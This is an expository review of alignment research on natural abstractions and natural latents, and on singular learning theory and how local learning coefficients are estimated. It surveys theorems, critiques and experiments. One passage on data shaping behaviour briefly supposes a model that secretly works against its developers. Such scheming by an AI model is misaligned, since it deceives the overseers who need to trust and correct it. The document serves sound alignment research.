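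Both reviews objected that the theorems concerned infinite limits. The speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so most useful concepts would vanish in the limit. Soares found that Wentworth's theorem about redundant information needed infinitely many variables and asked how it could explain the concept of a window, when there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth agreed this was a problem and later said the finite case had been harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem answers this objection well, because it needs only two sets of observations and has explicit error bounds.

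The choice of variables is still a problem, because it can change which information is redundant. Chan, Lang and Jenner described two particles that are either both on the left or both on the right. If we describe the system by the position of each particle, the side they are on is redundant, since we can tell it from either position. We could instead give their centre of mass and the distance between them, as physicists often do. Then we can tell the side only from the centre of mass, so nothing is redundant.

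Wentworth replied that the laws of physics are local, so space and time provide a strongly preferred way to divide the world. On this view, it makes no sense to mix the states of five distant places into one variable. This seems right for a camera looking at a room, but one critic answered that the centre of mass is a reasonable description even though it mixes the states of many particles. The 2025 theorem doesn't help here, since it assumes Alice and Bob have already agreed on the division.

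A related criticism was that the theory ignored how minds encode information. Suppose Bob stores an encrypted copy of everything Alice knows. In information theory, Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's, even if breaking the code would take longer than the age of the universe. Wentworth accepted this criticism completely and said in 2023 that he was working on it. But the theorem has the same gap, because it guarantees that a translation exists without limiting how hard it is to compute. This may be the most serious remaining gap for anyone who hopes to find human concepts in a network.

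Soares also questioned a result Wentworth had adapted from statistics, the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. The theorem applies when a small summary of a large system contains everything relevant to some set of parameters, as the number of heads in a series of tosses does for a coin's bias. In that case, the probabilities have a convenient mathematical form. Soares thought that starting from this premise came close to assuming the conclusion, because a theory of abstraction should explain why such summaries exist. Wentworth conceded that this was a big gap. He also told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof of a link between this theorem and redundant information was wrong, and that he thought the claim itself was 80% likely to be false.

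The larger claims had even less support. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that no theorem showed that minds converge on the same abstractions, that abstractions are discrete, or that they are low-dimensional. Wentworth had once called the last claim "basically proven", but he admitted that this was too strong. The 2025 theorem supports the convergence claim by showing that natural latents over the same observations are equivalent, but it doesn't show that training produces these latents or that they are low-dimensional. Kosoy added that the program should pay more attention to learning theory, since a concept can be natural and still take too much data or computation to learn.

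Chan, Lang and Jenner were also worried by the lack of experiments. Wentworth had called the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim, and three times in 2021 he seemed optimistic about testing it soon, but almost two years after he announced the project, no major test had appeared. He replied that he had run some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that he ran experiments to learn what he needed, not to convince other people. He thought researchers who test a theory before they have the right definitions often measure something other than what they intended. This is a fair warning, but by then other interpretability researchers were already finding out which features different networks share, without using his theory.

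One of the three critics later wrote that they still stood by their objections but thought the review's impact had been limited, because people now discussed natural abstractions much less. The critic guessed that this was partly because Wentworth was writing less about the subject and had stopped mentoring at MATS, and because other areas of AI safety had attracted more interest.

### Too many natural latents

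Soares suspected that if the definition is loose enough to include windows, there will be a vast number of natural abstractions, a possibility the theorem also leaves open. Which ones a mind pays attention to would then depend on its architecture, training and goals. The hypothesis could be technically true and still be of little use for finding human values in an AI.

The theorem rules this out only when the division of the observations is fixed. With 20 measurements, there are about 1.7 billion ways to choose two separate groups as X₁ and X₂. Many of these pairs will have no interesting natural latent, but a picture has far more than 20 pixels, so even if only a tiny fraction of its pairs have one, that could still be an enormous number. Two agents might each use only natural latents and still have few concepts in common because they looked at different parts of the data.

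Other critics doubted that redundancy is what concepts have in common. One commenter asked where the number three is in a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water. No single object reveals that there are three of them, yet the concept seems about as natural as any. Another commenter thought the theory doesn't distinguish individual objects, like a particular tree, from kinds of object, like trees in general.

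Sam Eisenstat's condensation is a rival theory of concepts that deals more directly with how many latents there should be. It works like a filing system in which each latent has a label listing the observations it bears on. To recover an observation, a reader must consult every latent whose label includes it. The aim is to recover any group of observations from as little information as possible.

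Suppose three weather stations all report the season, and two of them, in the same valley, also report the valley's wind. The wind is independent of the season, and every station also has random readings of its own. No exact natural latent covers all three stations. The latent would have to include the wind, because otherwise the two valley stations would remain correlated given the latent. But it would also have to be recoverable from the third station, whose readings contain no information about the wind. Condensation handles this case by giving the season a label for all three stations and the wind a label for the two in the valley.

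With only two observations, X₁ and X₂, a perfect condensation contains a natural latent. Let S be the latent labeled for both observations, and let A and B be the latents labeled for X₁ and X₂ alone. Recovering X₁ requires S and A. If this uses no more information than X₁ contains, then X₁ must determine S, and by the same argument so must X₂ (the redundancy condition). If recovering both observations uses no more information than they jointly contain, A and B can share nothing beyond what is in S, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given S (the mediation condition).

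Eisenstat also proved that, under suitable conditions, two good condensations of the same observations have latents that approximately correspond. This result covers a whole system of concepts, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's theorem covers one latent at a time, so Eisenstat's theory is a better candidate for describing a mind with many overlapping concepts. But it too starts from a given list of observations, so it doesn't solve the problem of the two particles. It also measures only information, not how long the translation takes to compute.

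### The plan in 2025

Wentworth says his overall plan has changed little since 2023. He still wants to clear up confusion about agency and abstraction, use the results to interpret AI systems reliably, look inside them for a good target, and then retarget the search. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he adds that this is only one of many plans, and that he works on abstraction because most of the others seem to need it too.

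The main change is in what Wentworth works on. He spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents. He and Lorell published more about them in 2025, and some of the recent work in the area took place in the Dovetail fellowship, but the two shifted their focus to finding the next piece of theory, a search Wentworth describes as wide open. He once called the core theory 80% finished, which Chan, Lang and Jenner disputed. He now presents natural latents as the first mathematical piece of a future theory, which seems much more accurate.

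Several of the open problems concern what natural latents leave out. The theory can identify which quantities matter in an electronic circuit, such as the voltages, but it doesn't yield the laws that relate them or explain which ways of representing them are natural. Wentworth also wants to know why so many technical diagrams, from circuit diagrams to dependency graphs, consist of boxes joined by lines. If systems are built this way at a high level, a theory of abstraction should be able to prove it.

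One commenter suggested instead that people draw such diagrams because they can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need a huge number of arrows. If this explanation is right, the diagrams reflect human limitations more than they reflect the world, and a more capable AI might not need them.

In the "mind-first prong", which searches inside trained networks, Wentworth would like to find general laws for how patterns in the training data become part of a network, and then use these laws to learn facts about the world. He says such networks should ideally learn from images or video. Language models are easier to study in some ways because people can ask them questions, but they are a weaker test of the hypothesis because they learn from text that people wrote. A language model that has the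 concept of a tree may have acquired it from us. A network that learned the concept from video alone would be better evidence that the concept comes from the world, although people also choose what to film.

Critics of the update doubted that the plan was on schedule. In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell estimated they would have to be three to four times as productive to feel they were on track. One commenter quoted this and accused them of jumping from a few examples to a general theory, a mistake Francis Bacon had warned against. Another compared a formula for good concepts to a formula for a strong economy, and doubted that a single idea could account for either. Wentworth persists because he thinks engineering tends to work well where a solid theory already exists. Even if powerful AI comes soon, he plans to keep working on theory until very late, because people will have to understand the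 subject well enough to tell real progress by an AI from plausible nonsense.

### Evidence from trained networks

Before 2024, the evidence was mixed. Chan, Lang and Jenner noted that different image networks often learn similar features and circuits, and that AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, developed some of the concepts human players use. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle. But only some animals' brains arrange these neurons in a pinwheel pattern, which suggests that minds can share a feature while organising it differently.

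Networks that score alike on familiar questions can also have learned quite different things, even when they were trained in nearly the same way. R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random choices made during this further training. On ordinary test questions, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Scores on questions of this kind ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

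Chan had found something similar with Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda in 2023. They trained small networks on problems from group theory, such as working out the result of two successive rearrangements. Even when the networks had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order, they learned different representations, and in different orders.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, drew much more attention to the question in 2024. They argued that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. Among 78 image models, those that could do more tasks were also more alike. To compare language models with image models, they gave the language models 1,024 captions from Wikipedia and the image models the matching pictures. For each caption and its picture, they listed the ten most similar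 pairs according to a language model and the ten most similar according to an image model, then counted how many were on both lists.

Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 means that the lists are identical. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. The best pairs therefore shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that modern networks largely converge on common representations, which is a generous reading of the comparison between text and images.

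Later tests have supported a narrower version of the claim. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues studied models that turn a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. They trained a system to translate one model's embeddings into another's without showing it the same text in both forms. In the best cases, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This is much stronger evidence of common structure than a few shared neighbours, because the system had only the overall shape of each model's representations to work from. But all the models learned from human text, so they could have inherited their common structure from the people who wrote it.

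In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that larger networks can score higher on measures of similarity simply because they are larger. To correct for this, they measured how far each score exceeded the scores they got after shuffling the items to remove any real correspondence. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of representations disappeared. Text and image models still agreed on which items were near each other, but not on how far apart they were.

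This is good evidence against the idea that networks are all approaching the same complete picture of the world. It is weaker evidence against Wentworth's hypothesis, which doesn't require two minds to agree on every distance. But agreement about neighbours is also weak evidence for his hypothesis, because two models can both place a spaniel near a terrier without having a distinct concept of a dog. None of these tests measured whether the shared structure satisfied mediation or redundancy.

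It is also unclear what result would count against the hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), a critique, takes the hypothesis to be that a wide variety of systems will converge on the same abstractions. In a related discussion, a critic asked what would be strong evidence against this if examples of systems that had not converged did not count. Defenders can always say that the claim was only about most minds, or that those minds had no need for the concept.

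The 2025 theorem allows a more precise test of the hypothesis, though an experiment can't refute the theorem. Researchers could train networks with different architectures on the same video and choose two separate parts of each scene in advance. They could then look for a variable in one network that nearly meets both conditions, and measure how well a simple translator recovers it from the other networks. If the networks make the same predictions and such variables are common, but simple translators usually fail to recover them, the hypothesis fails in the sense that matters for interpreting an AI.

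## Singular learning theory: how the shape of the loss affects what is learned

Networks that fit their training data equally well can behave differently on new inputs, as the 100 copies of BERT did. Singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades, partly explains which solution a learner ends up with. It starts from the shape of the loss, meaning how the loss rises as the parameters move away from a good setting.

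### Why counting parameters fails

Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by its number of parameters. If a model has d parameters and learns from n examples, its loss on new data should exceed the best achievable loss by about d/(2n). By this formula, a network with 500,000 parameters that learns from 50,000 images of handwritten digits should have an excess loss of about 5. That would be worse than guessing among the ten digits, which gives a loss of 2.3, yet networks of this size recognise digits well. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025), one of the leaders of Timaeus, calls this a central mystery of the early deep learning revolution.

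SLT starts from the fact that many parameters are redundant. For example, many networks use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it does not change what the network computes. Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings always make different predictions and, roughly, the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best setting. All other models, including neural networks, are singular.

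Carroll, in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, explains that discarding the redundant parameters and counting the rest gives the effective number of parameters only in the simplest cases. For example, if the loss is w⁴, its curvature at w = 0 is zero, so counting the curved directions would give zero effective parameters, even though changing w changes the loss.

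### Measuring complexity by volume

Watanabe instead measures how quickly good parameter settings become scarce as the standard rises. Around a minimum w*, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a positive whole number. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Watanabe defined it for the best setting overall, but, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out, people rarely have access to that setting. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, extended the definition to any local minimum.

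Suppose the loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε, so λ is 1. In general, a regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2. If the loss is w⁴, those settings run from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

The loss w₁²w₂² takes a little more work. Let both parameters lie between −1 and 1. The good settings are those with |w₁w₂| below √ε, and they form a cross around the two axes. If |w₁| is below √ε, w₂ can have any value, but for larger |w₁|, |w₂| has to stay below √ε/|w₁|. Adding up the area gives

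V(ε) = 4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. The logarithm grows too slowly to change the exponent.

| Loss | V(ε) | λ | How much V shrinks when ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 100 times |
| w₁²w₂² | 4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) | 1/2 | About 6 times |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | About 3 times |

Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. λ is different from the width of the valley around a minimum. The losses w² and 100w² both have λ = 1/2, although the range of low-loss values of w is ten times narrower for 100w².

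A network that only multiplies its input by two matrices shows how far λ can fall below d/2. If the input and output each have 100 numbers and the middle layer has r, the network has 200r parameters. Its learning coefficient is

λ = r(200 − r)/2

For r = 100, this is 5,000, half the value for a regular model with 20,000 parameters. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) estimated λ for 20 such networks and found a curve of the expected shape, though somewhat lower. Mathematicians have derived exact coefficients for linear networks like this one. For three-layer networks with smooth nonlinear units, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only an upper bound.

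### The trade-off between accuracy and simplicity

A Bayesian learner spreads its probability over many parameter settings. After n examples, the probability of a region U is proportional to

Z_n(U) = ∫_U exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

where L_n is the average loss on the examples and φ is the prior. A setting contributes almost nothing if its loss is many times 1/n above the minimum. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−n L_n(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), which shrinks like n^(−λ) apart from logarithmic factors. Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free-energy formula:

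F_n(U) = −ln Z_n(U) = n L_n(w*) + λ ln n + smaller terms

The region with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. For a regular model, λ = d/2, and the free energy formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have long used to choose between models.

The loss is multiplied by n and the complexity only by ln n, so accuracy eventually wins. Suppose solution A has a coefficient of 10, while solution B has a coefficient of 50 and a loss that is lower by 0.01. Ignoring the smaller terms,

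F_n(A) − F_n(B) = 0.01n − 40 ln n

B becomes more probable than A when n/ln n reaches 40/0.01 = 4,000, at about 43,000 examples. The change is abrupt. At 42,000 examples A is more than 300 times as probable as B, and at 43,300 B is more than 300 times as probable as A. Hoogland compares such jumps to phase transitions in physics.

If two solutions have the same loss, which one is more probable depends only on the coefficient λ, at this level of approximation. After 10,000 examples, the simpler solution is 10,000 times as probable as the other if its λ is lower by 1. *Patterning* (2026) uses this equal-loss case when choosing training data to favour one algorithm over another.

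Watanabe also proved that a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new data approaches λ/n after n training examples. A network with λ = 50 would have an excess loss of 0.001 after 50,000 examples, however many parameters it had.

### From training data to behaviour

The case for using SLT in alignment is that developers control a model mainly through its training data. In *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper from Timaeus and several universities, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that the data affect the model's behavior through the shape of the loss. The data determine this shape, which influences which solution training finds and therefore the network's internal structure. That structure then determines what the network does on inputs unlike those it trained on.

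Hoogland points out in his talk that alignment methods are mostly ordinary training methods with different data. For example, pretraining and instruction tuning both train a model to predict the next token, first of internet text and then of helpful answers. When someone asked why data matter more than architecture or computing power, he said that the same architecture trained on different data gives completely different models, whereas different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations.

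The free-energy formula suggests how good data could lead to a bad model. Let B be the behaviour developers want, with all its exceptions and moral distinctions, and let A be a shortcut that gives the right answer on most of the training examples. Even if B has the lowest possible loss, a Bayesian learner will favour A until it has seen enough data. When the difference in loss is small, ordinary tests may not reveal which one the model has learned.

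This is a useful warning, but it assumes that the aligned solution is the more complex one, which nobody has measured for a real system. A model that secretly works against its developers might need more machinery than one that does what they ask. The basic theory also assumes that the examples are independent draws from a fixed source, but in reinforcement learning the model's actions affect what data it receives next. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list this as a further challenge, and they admit that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

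Hoogland argues for trying anyway with a historical analogy. In 1817 a steam boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, along with safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics later explained how engines behave at the higher temperatures and pressures that engineers were moving towards. Hoogland compares safety valves to the guardrails on today's AI systems, and pressure tests to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. He thinks AI will also need a theory comparable to thermodynamics. But the committee could recommend sensible precautions without the theory, and the example doesn't show how many later explosions the theory prevented.

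### Whether SLT explains generalisation

Hoogland (2023) had earlier argued for SLT on the grounds that other theories had failed to explain why networks learn so well. In *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, he complained that most results in the field "are not actually deep, about learning, or even theories". Among other things, he criticized older bounds that depend on the whole range of functions a network can represent. SLT instead deals with individual solutions, and he thought it was the most likely route to a theory of deep learning.

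One commenter, Ege Erdil, asked for concrete predictions, because theorists had mostly explained things people had already observed. Another said SLT predicted less about real networks than a theory Hoogland had dismissed, the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks. Hoogland agreed that he hadn't yet presented enough evidence.

The most detailed criticism came that November from Skalse (2023), in *My criticism of singular learning theory*. A common complaint is that SLT describes Bayesian posteriors while developers use gradient descent. Joar Skalse, who had worked on generalisation himself, explicitly rejected this complaint because he thought the two behave similarly in practice. His main objection was that a low learning coefficient doesn't have to mean a simple function. He illustrated it with a machine that has 15 parameters and learns polynomials:

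f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the machine has to fit a single data point, (1, 1). Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit it, and the constant seems simpler. Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lower λ because it leaves more parameters free to vary. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on SLT, wasn't sure this was right, and his doubt was justified. Representing either function requires the machine to get five polynomial coefficients right. Each adds 1/2 to λ, whether it is one parameter or a product of several, just as w₁²w₂² has the same λ as w². Both functions therefore have λ = 5/2, and x⁴ is favored only by logarithmic factors.

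The smaller machine f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂³ properly illustrates Skalse's point. θ₂ has to be near 0 to represent x⁴. Its cube hardly changes there, so the loss grows only like θ₂⁶ and θ₂ adds 1/6 to λ. Representing the constant 1 requires θ₂ to be near 1, where it adds the usual 1/2. θ₁ adds another 1/2 in each case, so λ is 2/3 for x⁴ and 1 for the constant, which means this machine really is biased towards x⁴.

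Murfet accepted that such machines exist, but explained that λ measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct solution within a particular model, which is different from how simple the function is in general. Skalse expected low λ and simplicity to go together in neural networks, but said that the explanation depends on this assumption, which SLT doesn't supply. He also thought theorems about unlimited data were of little help with the puzzle of how networks generalise from so little data, because classical theory already explains why learners generalise when they have enough.

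Murfet thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also conceded that introductory posts about SLT could give readers the wrong impression, and said SLT's value at that point lay in understanding phase transitions and how structure emerges.

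To explain why low λ might go with simplicity in networks, Hoogland gave the example of a network whose output is a series of straight segments. If two neighbouring segments line up, the function becomes simpler, and the hidden joint between them can move without changing the output. This extra freedom lowers λ. The example gives a good reason to expect a correlation, but it doesn't prove that the correlation holds for large networks.

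Experiments partly support it. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image network, and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower estimated coefficients and better accuracy on new images, even when nearly all the training losses had fallen to zero. But Lakkapragada reports in a footnote that, on sine waves, a wide network meant to memorise had a lower estimate than a linear model built to generalise. The coefficient may therefore be informative about different solutions in one architecture without being a fair way to compare architectures.

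### Gradient descent and limited data

Murfet saw a larger gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent than Skalse did. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent does not necessarily find the most probable parameters. They respond by making predictions from the Bayesian theory and testing them on ordinary networks. In the example they cite, small transformers first approached a simpler, general solution and later moved to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks. Timaeus counts this among SLT's experimentally confirmed predictions, though the result shows only that training steps can play a similar role to extra data in this setting.

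A more cautious use of the theory is to describe the network that training has already produced. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the parameters around a point on the training path as a "local Bayesian model". Researchers can then study the shape of the loss near that point without assuming that gradient descent selects parameters the way Bayesian inference does. However, this approach doesn't predict which parameters training will reach next.

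Lakkapragada tried to predict how long such a change takes, using grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Of 500 small networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, 168 grokked. The change in free energy was related to the delay in the expected direction, but the fit was poor. In 60 networks of another kind, the relation was in the opposite direction, and it reversed again when Lakkapragada identified the transitions by a cruder method.

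This failure is only weak evidence against SLT. Lakkapragada had borrowed the hypothesis from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends on the energy barrier between start and finish, not on the difference in energy between them. The free-energy formula gives only the difference. It predicts which solution a Bayesian learner should favour, but predicting when a network will change its behaviour also requires a theory of the barriers.

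Limited data are a more serious problem. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts that SLT becomes exact as the number of examples goes to infinity, but argues that with finite data, the errors for a network with many parameters could be enormous. Even a modest error matters in the example with solutions A and B. If the smaller terms favour A by 100, B overtakes A at about 54,000 examples instead of 43,000.

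The same difficulty appears in another of Lakkapragada's experiments, which estimated λ for polynomials of degree d. These are regular models, so λ should be about d/2, but the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs covered a narrower range. A plausible explanation is that some terms are too small to matter. If x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, then x¹⁰⁰⁰ is never larger than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so no realistic amount of data would reveal its coefficient. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different polynomials become identical on a restricted range, which can't be right because two different polynomials agree at only finitely many points. An estimate that ignores negligible terms may be more useful than the exact λ, but Watanabe's theorems no longer guarantee what it means.

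### The 2026 dispute over deep learning theory

By 2026, Hoogland's complaint about shallow theory had become part of a wider argument about whether deep learning can have a theory at all. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) claim that a physics-like theory is emerging. They call it "learning mechanics" and want it to provide simple laws for large-scale quantities and predictions that experiments can refute. One of their best examples is a method for choosing a learning rate on a small network and then reusing that rate on a much larger one.

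Simon and colleagues give SLT a single paragraph. They say its followers share their goal of finding a fundamental mechanics of learning and a rigorous basis for interpretability, but use different tools. SLT researchers take a Bayesian view and treat training as a series of phase transitions governed by the shape of the loss. Simon and colleagues hope the two groups will share tools, but don't judge how well SLT's predictions have held up. They say any account of why deep learning favours simple functions will depend on specific properties of networks and natural data. This is close to what Skalse and Murfet agreed was missing from SLT.

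*Quick Paper Review*, a LessWrong review of the learning mechanics paper, mentions SLT only in a list. The reviewer found the practical applications weak and noted that learning mechanics isn't meant to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned. SLT researchers are more ambitious, since Timaeus hopes to read such algorithms from the geometry of the loss, but the criticism of weak practical applications applies to their work too.

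A commenter on the review argued that sophisticated theories of learning had failed to explain the leading language models because much of the complexity is in the data. The reviewer answered that generalisation also depends on the network and its training, and asked why a theory of data would be any more useful. SLT takes both data and architecture into account, because λ depends on both. But exact values of λ are known for few networks, so researchers usually train a network first and estimate λ afterwards. To make the kind of prediction Erdil asked for in 2023, they would have to calculate the loss and λ of each competing solution from the data and architecture, then predict before training which one the network will learn.

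## How reliable local learning coefficient estimates are in real networks

Lau and colleagues estimate λ for a real network by making small random changes to the trained parameters and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The loss rises relatively little if the solution is simple in SLT's sense.

### From a rise in loss to a coefficient

Let w* be the trained parameters, n the number of training examples and L_n the average loss on them. The estimate is

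λ̂ = nβ · (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/ln n

where E is an average over random settings w near w*. Settings with a low loss are more likely, with a density proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)).

The factor nβ follows from the volume formula. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum grows like ε^λ, so the volume at a rise of about ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Writing a for nβ and ignoring logarithms, the average rise multiplied by a is

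a · ∫ ε · ε^(λ−1) e^(−aε) dε / ∫ ε^(λ−1) e^(−aε) dε = λ

Physicists call β an inverse temperature. With β = 1, the loss would typically rise by only λ/n, which random variation in the training data can easily hide. Setting β to 1/ln n makes the rise ln n times larger. Watanabe proved that the estimate is then right on average as n goes to infinity, provided the samples come from this distribution.

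To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise. Each step is

w_new = w − (s/2) · [nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √s · z

Here s is the step size, L_m is the loss on a random batch of m examples, and z is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The gradient lowers the loss, the noise usually raises it, and the term with γ pulls the parameters back towards w*.

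For the network of two 100 × 100 matrices, with 20,000 parameters and λ = 5,000, nβ is about 72,400 if n is a million. The chain of samples starts at w*, where the loss is, say, 0.500. The loss climbs as the noise moves the parameters away from the minimum, then levels off. If the samples from the climb are discarded and the rest have an average loss of 0.569, the estimate is 72,400 × 0.069, or about 5,000. An error of 0.001 in the average loss would change the estimate by about 72.

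### What the settings change

Suppose the loss rises by ½hx² when one parameter moves a distance x from its trained value, where h is the curvature. This parameter should add 1/2 to the estimate, whatever h is. For this simple loss, one can calculate what SGLD gives instead.

The pull multiplies each direction's contribution by nβh/(nβh + γ), so very flat directions add almost nothing. In the example, γ = 1 halves the contribution of a direction with a curvature of 0.000014, and γ = 100 halves the contribution of one with a curvature of 0.0014.

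The sampler needs small steps to handle steep directions, but these make it slow to explore flat ones. For linear networks with about a million parameters, Lau and colleagues used a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁸, 50,000 steps and a million examples. With these settings, a direction with a curvature of 100 contributes about 10% too much to the estimate, and one with a curvature of 1,000 contributes about ten times what it should. The chain diverges if any direction's curvature exceeds roughly 1,100. A direction with a curvature of 0.001 has reached only about 17% of its proper contribution when the chain stops.

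| Setting | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size s | The chain doesn't finish exploring, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors inflate the estimate, or the chain diverges |
| Pull γ | The chain may wander to a different solution | Flat directions stop counting |
| Inverse temperature β | Samples reach losses so high that the volume formula may not apply | Accidents of the training data can hide the rise in loss |
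| Number of steps | The estimate is too low | The computation takes longer, and the chain has more time to wander |

A chain that stops too early can also measure curvature instead of λ. At the start, noise dominates and spreads every parameter by about the same amount, so the rise in loss is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, an older measure of flatness. For example, the losses w² and 100w² have the same λ, but a very short chain gives an estimate 100 times higher for the second. Short chains can therefore rank two networks in the wrong order even if a researcher uses the same settings for both.

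### Linear networks with known coefficients

The main test uses deep linear networks (those with two or more matrices), whose exact coefficients Miki Aoyagi derived. Furman and Lau (2024) say in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that the original work on the estimator had recovered true values only in two-parameter toy models. They built random linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates followed the theoretical values closely, even when the sampling chain started from a solution found by training instead of the exact one.

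Lau and colleagues include what appear to be the same experiments in a later version of their paper, so the two papers aren't independent confirmations. They tested about 100 networks for most sizes and 54 for the largest, and lost some runs because chains diverged. They plot the errors but don't give an average. Lakkapragada's estimates for small linear networks came out somewhat low, so other people may not get such close agreement.

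Furman and Lau acknowledged that the comparison also had a weakness. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all perfect solutions, while the estimator measures one particular solution. Suppose a network of two 100 × 100 matrices has to output zero for every input. λ is 3,750 if both matrices contain only zeros, but 5,000 if the first matrix copies its input and the second contains only zeros. An estimate of 3,750 for the second solution would have matched the formula exactly, despite being 25% too low.

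Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, fixed this by constructing solutions whose own coefficients they could calculate. They compared SGLD with four other samplers on networks of roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters. At these sizes they used only the most degenerate solutions, which have the lowest λ, because calculating the true λ of other solutions took too long above about 10,000 parameters.

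All five samplers could bring the average error close to zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. Two adaptive versions of SGLD, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, gave the best results in large networks. They adjust the step size for each parameter according to its recent gradients, which helps when a network has both steep and flat directions. RMSPropSGLD's failures are also easy to detect, because when the step size is too large it returns estimates far above d/2, the highest value the coefficient can take in a network with d parameters.

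In the small networks, SGLD was accurate for typical solutions but underestimated the values for the most degenerate ones. RMSPropSGLD overestimated the values for typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Both errors exaggerate the difference between simple and complex solutions. They don't necessarily change the ranking, but they could make a change during training look larger than it was.

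Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted how often each sampler ranked two networks correctly by local learning coefficient. The adaptive samplers ranked networks well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values, which helps anyone who only wants to compare networks. But the networks tested were very different. In the class with about ten million parameters, widths ranged from 500 to 2,000, so the matrices in one network could have 16 times as many entries as those in another. Two checkpoints (copies of a network saved at different points in training) may differ by only a few per cent, so they may be harder to rank.

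It is also unclear how far success with linear networks carries over to other networks. In a linear network, λ is always half the number of independent conditions that nearby parameters must satisfy to keep the loss at its minimum. This rule fails for a loss like w⁴, where there is one condition but λ is 1/4. No general proof fills this gap yet, because existing proofs that SGLD converges assume that gradients don't grow too quickly. Hitchcock and Hoogland showed that even linear networks with two or more layers violate this assumption, so they can show that the samplers often work but can't yet explain why.

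### Networks without a known answer

For ordinary nonlinear networks, researchers can check whether different methods agree. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with an older sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step and corrects numerical errors. On a network with fewer than 1,000 parameters and datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, the two gave almost identical estimates, and SGLD was much faster on large datasets. This is good evidence that using small batches introduced little error in this test, but weaker evidence that the estimates were right. Both samplers started from the same solution and used the same step size, so they could have missed the same regions.

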